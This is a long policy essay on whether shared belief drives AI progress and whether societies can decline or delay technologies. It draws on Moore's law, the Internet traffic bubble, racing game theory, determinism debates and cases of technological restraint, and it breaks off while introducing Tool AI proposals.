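In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling about every two years. Nothing in physics requires either rate, but the industry came to plan around the forecast, which became known as Moore's law.

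In Scientific American's interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because "people know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive". He thought it had helped Japanese companies most, because the industry's direction had looked almost random to them until they noticed that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last. After that, they could plan as well as anyone. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore could at first hardly bear to say the law's name, and relaxed only when it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". A chip factory needs materials and machines from many suppliers to be ready at the same time, so in 1993 members of the US Semiconductor Industry Association wrote the first shared roadmap.

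In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie shows how designers built to an expected rate of progress. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer makers broadly expected speeds to rise tenfold every five years, or about 58% a year. The designer of one machine, the ETA 10, told MacKenzie that it therefore had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. New chips would make it about four times as fast, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. Designers aimed for the expected speed instead of the highest possible one because a faster machine would have been more likely to fail, and few customers paid more than $20 million. This partly explains why the trend was so smooth.

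Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law stayed accurate partly because people kept changing it, which is a reason not to give belief in the law too much credit. Moore's 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. By the early 1980s people were applying the law to the densest memory chips, with a slower rate of growth. The law was a series of predictions, each fitted to the industry of its time, rather than a single prediction that held for decades. The shared target clearly helped companies coordinate, but nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it.

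### The Internet traffic that never came

In the late 1990s people in business and government often repeated the claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.5-fold a year. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) cites an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper that attributed the figure to UUNet, a large Internet carrier. In a later message Odlyzko added that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole Internet.

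That same year, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) gave a better estimate of traffic growth, about 100% a year. Traffic had grown at the higher rate for a while, rising about 100-fold in 1995 and 1996 as web browsers spread and online services moved their customers to the Internet. But *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that by 1997 traffic was again doubling every year, as it had in the early 1990s.

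They also showed that simple arithmetic was enough to cast doubt on the popular claim. The main US research network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If that had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month, enough to send every American user 5 megabits a second, day and night. Actual traffic on all US backbones was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month.

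Telecommunications companies built networks for traffic that did not exist. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the potential capacity of long-distance fiber in the United States grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. The crash came in 2000, when investors noticed the excess capacity.

In 1998 Britain's academic network doubled its link to the United States. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third and that about two-thirds of the enlarged link was idle. The network's press release had implied that users took up the new capacity almost at once, and many people had assumed that users would fill any capacity a company installed.

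### Why belief worked for chips and failed for fiber

Let *f* be the yearly growth that people expect and *g* the growth that follows. In the simplest case,

*g* = *a* + *b* × *f*

where *a* is the growth that would happen anyway and *b* is how much each extra point of expected growth adds to real growth. The forecast comes true when *g* equals *f*, which happens at *f* = *a*/(1 − *b*). Suppose chips would have improved by 20% a year without any shared target, and *b* is 0.5. Then a forecast of 40% produces 20 + 20 = 40% and proves correct. A forecast of 100% produces only 70%. If forecasters then lower their forecast to 70%, they get 55%, and further revisions bring them down toward 40%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Moore's revision of 1975. In the example a forecast of 100% is far too high and still raises growth from 20% to 70%, so an inaccurate forecast can have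 a large effect.

For Internet traffic, *b* was close to zero. People expected traffic to grow by more than 1,100% a year, but it grew by about 100%, as it had before anyone made the claim. Fiber companies could lay cable, but they couldn't make the public send more data. Chip makers, by contrast, controlled what they were forecasting and could see from each new product whether they had hit the target. There was plenty of evidence about traffic too, but Coffman and Odlyzko found that hardly anyone had been interested in looking at it.

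AI resembles chips in this respect. Investors' money buys compute, and in Whitfill and colleagues' equations, faster growth in compute lengthens time horizons almost in proportion. So believing that AI will improve quickly can make it improve faster. But belief can't change how hard new ideas are to find. If the returns to research are below 1, investors who expect an intelligence explosion will fund a larger spurt of progress, but the spurt will still fade. AI developers also can't make customers want enough of their product to repay the lenders, which is where the fiber companies failed.

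In the 1980s the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to produce general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute reports that people now universally regard it as a failure, and compares its reliance on more computing power and data with that of AI today. But the same bet has since paid off on much better hardware, so the episode shows only that money and official conviction are not enough when the technology isn't ready.

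### The charge that the story serves its tellers

Some critics think that if the forecast comes true, it will be mainly because people believed it. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, in the magazine Noema, argues that predictions of superintelligence justify enormous valuations for companies without steady profits, and that governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their national champions. In the essay's account, money and researchers then go to the largest language models, leaving less for other kinds of AI and narrowing the possible futures until the prediction comes true. The AI Now Institute likewise calls the promise of AGI central to the companies' sales pitch, and says it gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". As an example of this promise overriding other concerns, the institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive,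 who dismissed the climate impact of data centers by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

Critics also say the forecast distracts people from what AI is already doing. O'Sullivan writes that while officials debate extinction, software times Amazon warehouse workers' movements and decides where police patrol. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, quotes Meredith Whittaker, head of the messaging service Signal, as saying that talk of "science-fiction scenarios" diverts the public while a few companies amass computing and economic power. El Louadi's own case relied heavily on the absence of any sign that AI could improve itself, which was a fair point in November 2025 but is much weaker now that AI does a measurable share of the research at the leading companies.

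A similar problem affects O'Sullivan's claim that forecasters have always placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, near enough to attract money and far enough to avoid accountability. But over the past few years most estimates have moved to earlier dates, and AI has gained several of the predicted abilities.

The critics treat two stories as one, though they have opposite effects on regulation. The story of a race with China is an argument against rules, while the story of possible extinction has led people to demand them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite a California bill that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made developers liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues object that such bills steer attention toward speculative dangers. They may be right, but making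 AI companies liable for harm does not protect them.

Bareis and colleagues also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out reports and blogs, where much of the measurement of AI progress appears. The finding therefore applies more to academic journals than to today's forecasts.

Talk of superintelligence has distracted the public less than critics feared. American voters still limited data centers over electricity bills and water use.

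The history of missiles gives the critics better support. MacKenzie found that some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a country to strike first with nuclear weapons. Many of them did not fight the trend, because they assumed it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their silence helped it continue. People who dislike where AI is going could easily make the same mistake if they hear that nobody can stop it.

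### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

The most common form of that resignation is the argument from rivalry. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. Whether their belief matters depends on what the competitors want, which game theory describes in two ways.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. The numbers show how good each result is, first for A and then for B.

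| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Forecasts make no difference, since A would race even if it were certain that B would not. Only a change in the payoffs, for example through a treaty with penalties, would help.

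In the assurance game, A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A confident forecast that everyone will race pushes *p* below one half, which makes racing the sensible choice and the forecast correct. Trust is harder with more competitors. If A has four independent rivals, and any one of them could spoil the result by racing, each must be about 84% likely to hold back before A does better by holding back too.

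Developers who expect the winner to gain a lasting commercial or military lead are in a prisoner's dilemma. Those who think a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape everyone's control have little to gain by winning, and are in an assurance game. AI executives often talk as if they expect this loss of control, but compete as if the winner would gain a lasting lead.

The slogan also assumes that somebody else would get there at about the same time. This is doubtful for followers, which catch up cheaply by learning from models the leaders have already built. A leader that slowed down would therefore slow some of its followers too. The assumption is more plausible for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can each advance without the others.

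Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. This outcome corresponds to the 0 in the table for whoever holds back alone.

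On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers cite the February decision. The signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web and the center's newsletter.

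Anthropic is right that pausing alone is a losing move, and this holds in both games. But its reasoning treats its rivals' behavior as fixed. In an assurance game, rivals watch one another, and a company that withdraws a public promise gives the others a reason to lower their estimate of *p*. If Anthropic promised to pause provided the other leading developers did too, it would lose little in a prisoner's dilemma, because the others would refuse, and it could change the result in an assurance game. Anthropic also had a financial interest in not stopping, which is a reason to examine its argument closely, though the argument could still be correct.

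### What investors are responding to

Defenders of the forecasts reply that investors are paying for results. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026 because customers were buying software that already worked, not acting on a forecast about 2030. The fiber companies relied on a growth rate that almost no one had checked, whereas AI companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. And if AI progress simply followed expectations, it would have been close to what forecasters predicted, but most forecasts over the past two years were too low.

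This is a good answer to O'Sullivan's claim that the prediction came true because it attracted resources, not because it was accurate. In the equation above, it means *a* is large. But it doesn't account for all the money. Microsoft invested in OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, and lenders financed Anthropic's data centers before it had the revenue to repay them. The cloud companies' cash still comes largely from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so being able to afford data centers doesn't show that AI revenue will cover their cost.

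Early investors also had the kind of evidence the fiber companies lacked, because scaling curves already showed that larger training runs gave lower error. They invested before there was revenue because they believed the forecast, and the curves made that belief reasonable. So the forecast probably did speed AI up, mostly by persuading people to invest early in progress that was technically within reach. The largest investments, in data centers for 2028 and after, again depend on revenue that nobody has yet earned.

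### Why a future that rests on belief is hard to leave

Even if belief sustains the race, one person cannot end it by ceasing to believe. A banknote is worth something only because other people accept it, and a shopkeeper who decides that it is just paper still has to pay the rent with it. MacKenzie describes a technological trend as an institution in this sense, which lasts because people acquire an interest in its lasting and build it into their routines and calculations. He cites the economist Paul David on the typewriter keyboard, where an inferior layout could win because each buyer expected the others to choose it.

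In the assurance game, a developer's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if it stops believing in the race while its rivals continue. Contracts add to the pressure to keep going. Anthropic, for example, can't pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered unless it grows. Government promises may add pressure too. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable, and Bareis and Katzenbach warned of a "lock-in" in which investments must earn returns and promises must be kept.

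A boom or race that people join because others are joining is much more likely to survive a few of them changing their minds than all of them doing so together. Investors kept funding telecommunications networks for years after Coffman and Odlyzko published the true growth rate of internet traffic, then stopped almost at once. An AI race could end the same way, after an accident or debt default that all the competitors saw and knew the others had seen. Without such an event, they would need some other way to change course together.

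### Telling a cause from a report

IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* cites MacKenzie's remark that economics is "an engine, not a camera". To find out whether an AI forecast helps cause progress or only describes it, researchers need cases in which belief changed while the technology stayed the same. The sell-off of November 2026 comes close, because share prices and borrowing costs moved sharply within weeks while the models stayed the same. If companies cut their spending in 2027 although AI revenue kept growing, and progress slowed afterwards, a good part of that progress had depended on spending driven by belief. If spending kept following revenue, the forecasts mostly described an existing trend. The test is imperfect because the elections also made permits harder to get, so researchers should compare companies that build in the affected states with companies that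 don't.

The spread of results around a forecast can also help show whether developers treat it as a target. Supercomputer makers aimed at the expected speed and mostly stopped there. AI results have so far exceeded most published forecasts, which suggests that developers were not treating them as targets. If developers began to set their goals by METR's time-horizon curve, and new models then clustered on it, the curve's regularity would be weaker evidence about what the technology can do.

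The most useful evidence about the race would come from one leading developer slowing down in a way that others can verify. If the others slowed as well, they were in an assurance game, and forecasts of an unstoppable race had been helping to cause it. If they sped up to take the first developer's customers, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. Without such a slowdown, another developer's public answer to a conditional offer to pause would still provide some evidence with little sacrifice.

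If investment fell while doubling times kept getting shorter, that would count against the idea that belief causes the progress. Progress would then be feeding itself and would continue whether or not investors believed in it.

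## Whether a society can decline or redirect a profitable technology

If shared belief helps keep an AI race going, the competitors could end the race by changing their minds together. Technological determinists think this would only postpone the outcome. In their view, physics and economic incentives largely fix the path of technology, so a society that declines a profitable invention will end up with it anyway. If they are right, the critics' argument about money and power fails, because a different distribution of either would lead to the same technology.

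### The case that the future is already written

The boldest recent defense of this view comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

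1. Inventors often make the same invention independently at about the same time, so inventions must appear soon after their prerequisites do.
2. Societies that have never met develop the same technologies, so most problems must have one efficient solution.
3. Societies can restrain a technology only if it has a good substitute. If it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
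4. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them.

They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

Barnett and colleagues concede that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology. This concession is important because a singularity-style future has to arrive within years. If governments held back full automation until 2090, the Mechanize thesis could still be right, but nearly every forecast of a singularity would be wrong. The thesis also doesn't specify who will own the machines, so it doesn't support the premise that AI stays in few hands.

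The essay ends with a hiring notice. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for something inevitable, and points out that Marx also wrote a pamphlet to start a revolution he thought history guaranteed. But people can consistently work to bring an inevitable event closer. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models that work for individual users. The better objection is that inevitability gives nobody a reason to hurry. Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument for that, and theirs is that automation would bring medical cures and abundance sooner. Much of their dispute with their critics is therefore about whether a delay would be good, not whether it is possible.

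### How often inventors duplicate one another

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The writer Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* lists five inventors of the electric telegraph and four of photography.

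Such lists show that duplication happens, but not how often. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that measure the rate. Structural biologists usually deposit each protein model in a shared database before they publish it, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a project's whole life. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

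If an abandoned idea has a 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, there is a 54% chance (0.97<sup>20</sup>) that nobody publishes it within 20 years. Scientists who lose contact also start to work on different topics. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year.

Duplication is much more common for ideas that many people expect to be important, such as advanced AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that there wasn't enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Several companies now release models of similar ability within months of one another, so the loss of any one company would hardly matter. But they don't work independently, since they hire one another's researchers and learn from one another's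 models.

Drago replies that people created the conditions for those models. Google chose to publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a $1 billion pledge from donors who expected no return. Matthijs Maas, who studies how societies govern technology, suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that neural networks may have been delayed for decades because early funding and hardware had gone to AI based on explicit symbols and rules.

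This evidence best fits a middle position. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that people can strongly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. Nobody had to build GPT-4 in 2022, but it is hard to believe that people with cheap computers and the internet to train on would never have tried something similar.

### Wheels without carts

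When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both peoples had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently.

Drago answers that the Aztecs are a counterexample. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago thinks people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and notes that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

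Determinists can reasonably reply that competition favors societies that adopt useful technologies. A society can manage without carts as long as its neighbors do too, and the Spanish conquest showed what can happen when it meets a better-equipped rival. AI companies and governments watch one another constantly, so they are under far more pressure than the Aztecs were before 1519. This argument is stronger than the one from convergence, but it depends on rivalry, which requires the competitors to want what the race offers.

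Determinists also reply that ancient societies don't count as counterexamples. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner thought that technical change follows a predictable path only where capitalism directs it. Maas objects in *No True Scotland* that nobody has found a principled way to decide which societies to exclude. Historians still disagree about whether the industrial revolution needed coal, a large population, the printing press or a culture of improvement, so they can't say which earlier technologies were dead ends. Heilbroner may well be right about modern economies, but determinists who exclude the Aztecs because they had no carts can't also cite Aztec street grids as evidence for determinism.

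### Tools against full automation

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will win out over tools that still need a human operator. A company with humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no one there, while a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, and that any country that refuses to automate will fall far behind.

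Drago thinks tools could compete for a long time because many more individuals want to stay employable than there are companies that want to replace their staff. Toolmakers would have more customers, so they would improve their products faster and cut costs sooner. Drago also proposes narrow systems that are superhuman at one thing, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Part of this case is out of date. When Drago wrote in late 2025, agents were still so unreliable that people could dismiss them as "stumbling". Today's best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

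A deeper problem with Drago's plan is that AI tools and AI agents can run on the same model. Money spent on better tools often pays for better models, which also make better agents, whereas cheaper solar panels didn't make coal plants cheaper. Narrow systems largely avoid this problem, but they are less useful. Drago also admits that time is short, since people who have already lost their jobs can't pay for tools that would have helped them keep those jobs.

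The room-cleaning argument is also limited to work in which only cost and quality matter, and societies reserve some jobs for people regardless, as courts do with judges. Nor does it show when automation will win. But an intelligence explosion would require AI to automate only AI research, so tools could keep most workers employed while AI companies fully automated their own laboratories.

### Stopping, delaying and reordering

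People who argue about whether a society can control technology often mean different things by control. They may mean stopping a technology so that nobody ever builds it, delaying it, or changing which technologies arrive first.

Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and a defense against it in 15, leaving five years without protection. Delaying the danger or speeding up the defense by six years would close the gap. Both technologies would still arrive, so a determinist could say that people changed nothing important, although they may have avoided a disaster.

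In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg takes technological determinism seriously but still recommends changing the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg points out that this doesn't settle the order. Long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, Europeans would not have started such terrible epidemics in the Americas. Cryptographers are now deliberately changing the order by developing encryption that quantum computers can't break, before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption.

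Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, complains that people treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

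These examples show that valuable technologies can be delayed for a long time even when nobody has a good substitute. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no company or country was losing to a rival that already had penicillin.

Barnett and colleagues also treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, but it has improved before. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their missiles in 1972 partly because each had satellites that could count the other's launch sites. Better ways to verify what happens inside a data center might make similar agreements on AI possible. Determinists can fairly answer that institutions usually improve over decades, while the forecasts leave only a few years. Coordination would then have to improve faster than usual, or a modest early delay would have to give it time to improve.

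### Five test cases

The claim about substitutes is the most important of the four premises because it explains away most examples of restraint. According to Drago, it also makes the thesis impossible to refute, since a determinist can always say that a technology people gave up can't have been very valuable. The thesis becomes testable if researchers first judge a technology's advantage by what people knew at the time, then look at what happened.

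| Case | Advantage given up | Who had to hold back | How easy to detect a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The strongest deterrent a state can own | Every capable state, at least 31 of them | Fairly easy, because of large plants and test explosions | Nine states have them, and most programs ended |
| Nuclear electricity | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | One government at a time | Very easy | Some countries stopped, others slowed, France went ahead |
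| Human cloning | Small, and decades away | Every country with advanced fertility laboratories | Hard in the laboratory, easier after a birth | No confirmed case |
| Encryption controls, 1990s | Secure communication and software sales | Anyone with a computer | Almost impossible | The controls collapsed |
| Solar power | None, but governments paid extra for decades | Nobody | Nothing to detect | Solar became cheap |

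Barnett and colleagues choose nuclear weapons as the true test of whether a society can decline a technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to them, and many countries built and kept them. But Verfassungsblog reports that governments started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Sandberg says political pressure did more than law to limit the spread, and that the difficulty of obtaining the materials helped.

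The determinists' best answer is that many of the countries that gave up on nuclear weapons had a substitute in the United States' promise to defend them. And nobody stopped the technology, which had existed since 1945. Both sides are right, because a single state can decline even an overwhelming advantage, but humanity as a whole did not. If governments restrained AI in the same way, a few states would have it and the rest would not, which is close to the concentrated future that the critics want to avoid.

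Opponents got the planned Bodega Bay nuclear plant in California canceled in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from forgoing nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, with most of the deaths due to air pollution from other fuels.

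The restrictions also kept the technology expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut costs by a constant fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they were slower to learn how to build them cheaply, and this slower learning can prolong a delay.

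Barnett and colleagues say that this restraint was easy because people could burn coal, oil and gas instead. That was true for whoever made the decision, but the substitute was much worse for the people who breathed the smoke. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show real resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the value. The case shows that a country can decline a technology worth billions if the losses are spread thinly, but the gains from AI go largely to a few companies, which can lobby for them.

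**Human cloning.** Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and most countries later banned human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation is too short a test of these bans, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage. Sandberg's simpler explanation is that hardly anyone wanted human cloning.

Grace's related example is harder to dismiss. Countries could probably become more competitive by altering the genes of embryos, yet they have barely tried, and they didn't need an explicit agreement to hold back. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui altered embryos, China imprisoned him. This is good evidence that a shared norm can restrain scientists in rival countries. But the benefits of altering embryos would come only after the children grew up, whereas an AI company can earn money from a new model within weeks.

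**Encryption controls.** In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, which soon spread abroad. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls with a spare key that officials could obtain, but almost nobody wanted it. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but the government closed its best-known investigation, of Zimmermann, in 1996 without charges. By 2000 it had lifted most of the export restrictions.

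Encryption is the clearest case in the determinists' favor, because anyone could copy the software for free and undetected. Even so, US export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, because American companies sold deliberately weakened versions abroad for several years.

**Solar power.** Governments supported solar panels long before they could compete. Sandberg gives the industry's learning curve, in which the price falls by 20% each time the total number of panels ever sold doubles. If *Q* is that total,

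price ∝ *Q*<sup>−0.32</sup>,

because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> is about 0.8. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89%. If a panel starts out four times as expensive as its competitor, the industry needs about six doublings to catch up, and somebody has to buy panels at a loss until then. Once panels are cheap, customers buy them without help, which cuts the price further.

Drago calls this one of history's best examples of steering technology, but overstates renewable energy's share of electricity production at close to half. Renewables make up about half of the world's generating capacity but produce only about a third of its electricity, much of it from dams. A few governments brought cheap solar power forward, probably by decades. Even if it would have come eventually, as determinists can say, this counts against their claim that technologies arrive in roughly the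 same order whatever people do. But solar power was a substitute for something that people wanted less of, and it didn't make anyone give up coal.

### Which of these cases AI resembles

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, few people want it, or one authority makes the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. AI has features from both sets of conditions.

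Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium, because it requires scarce chips from a few suppliers and data centers large enough to see by satellite, and only a handful of companies can do it. Governments might therefore realistically prevent the next frontier model. They could not stop people from using the open-weight models already downloaded, because anyone with a copy can share it, as with encryption software, and no government can recall it.

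AI also becomes more like encryption over time, because training a given model takes less compute as software improves. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves about every 4.5 months, which would reduce it by a factor of 256 in three years. A training run that fills a one-gigawatt data center today would then need about four megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. Restraint would probably slow these gains, because fewer people would work on algorithms, but it wouldn't end them. A limit on large training runs could therefore delay progress by years, but it would become harder to enforce each year.

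In some ways, the comparison with nuclear power also makes restraining AI look easier than it is. AI Impacts notes that an inspector can easily recognize a nuclear plant under construction, whereas a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a regime that stops most of them removes most of the risk. If a single system could start an intelligence explosion, stopping most developers would not be enough.

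Maas finds that actors have restrained themselves more readily when a project needed many steps, with an uncertain payoff and no earnings along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at nearly every step, and several companies in at least two countries are building it. These are the main reasons to expect restraint to be harder with AI than it was with nuclear power.

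Public dislike of AI has grown since Maas wrote in 2022, as the November votes to limit data centers showed. Those votes resemble the early campaigns against nuclear plants, when people objected first to particular sites and later to the whole technology. They also affect the most visible part of AI. But a data center can move to another state or country more easily than demand for electricity can.

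A norm that researchers adopt early can hold back a potentially valuable technology, as it has with geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. AI researchers could have adopted a similar taboo decades ago, but many thousands of people have now built careers on the work. AI Impacts therefore doubts that such a taboo would work for AI.

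AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is more hopeful, arguing that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence that others could copy. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that companies will collect AI's economic benefits much faster than those of nuclear power, so politicians will be less willing to regulate AI. AI revenue has grown rapidly since then, which supports the commenter, although Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

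Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. They include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet version of the internet. Maas argues, probably correctly, that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget those that were planned but never built. But like the lists of simultaneous inventions, the collection contains only cases of one kind. To learn how often restraint succeeds, researchers would need a sample of technologies chosen before anyone knew the outcome. Some of the abandoned projects were also bad ideas, so they are not evidence about whether a society can decline a profitable technology.

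### Results that would count against each side

Determinists should say in advance how large and quick an advantage must be to make restraint impossible. Barnett and colleagues mention "quick, overwhelming" advantages but give no figures, so they could explain away almost any delay. A reasonable test would be a technology that would pay for itself within a few years, bring most of the profit to whoever built it, and have no good substitute. If every country able to build such a technology declined it for 20 years, the claim about substitutes would be false.

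For AI, the evidence could come sooner. If the leading developers agreed not to build a more capable system, and outsiders could verify that they kept the agreement for three years, that would be strong evidence against the determinists. Followers now trail the leaders by months, so three years would give them ample time to catch up. If instead a follower reached the prohibited level within a year and gained customers as a result, critics of determinism would have to admit that a few companies' choices don't control the outcome.

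The new limits on data centers offer a test that doesn't require any agreement. By the end of 2028, it should be clear whether the capacity that Texas, Georgia and Ohio turned away was built elsewhere. If total US capacity reaches the level builders had planned before the elections, that would fit the determinists' view that blocked development moves elsewhere. If it falls well short and companies don't make up the difference abroad, voters worried about their electricity bills will have slowed AI without trying to.

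Drago's hope for tools is also testable. If customers in 2028 still pay more for AI that helps their staff than for AI that replaces them, even in work where agents are reliable enough to do either, full automation is not inevitable. If they switch to replacement as soon as agents become reliable, preserving human work will require laws or subsidies.

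## What the proposed alternatives would need

The critics' argument holds only if people could carry out at least one alternative. Three alternatives have organized supporters and have been described in some detail. Two come from the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, which imagines one 2035 built on limited tools (Tool AI) and another built on decentralized defense (d/acc). The institute offers both as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". The third is an international agreement to halt or limit work on superintelligence.

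### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to AGI. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard limits on compute, stricter liability and safety standards to keep developers from building AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best people. A system with only one of these properties is a tool. For example, an auction bidding program is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo was brilliant only at the board game Go, where it beat the best human players. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Tools can still hurt people, but Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

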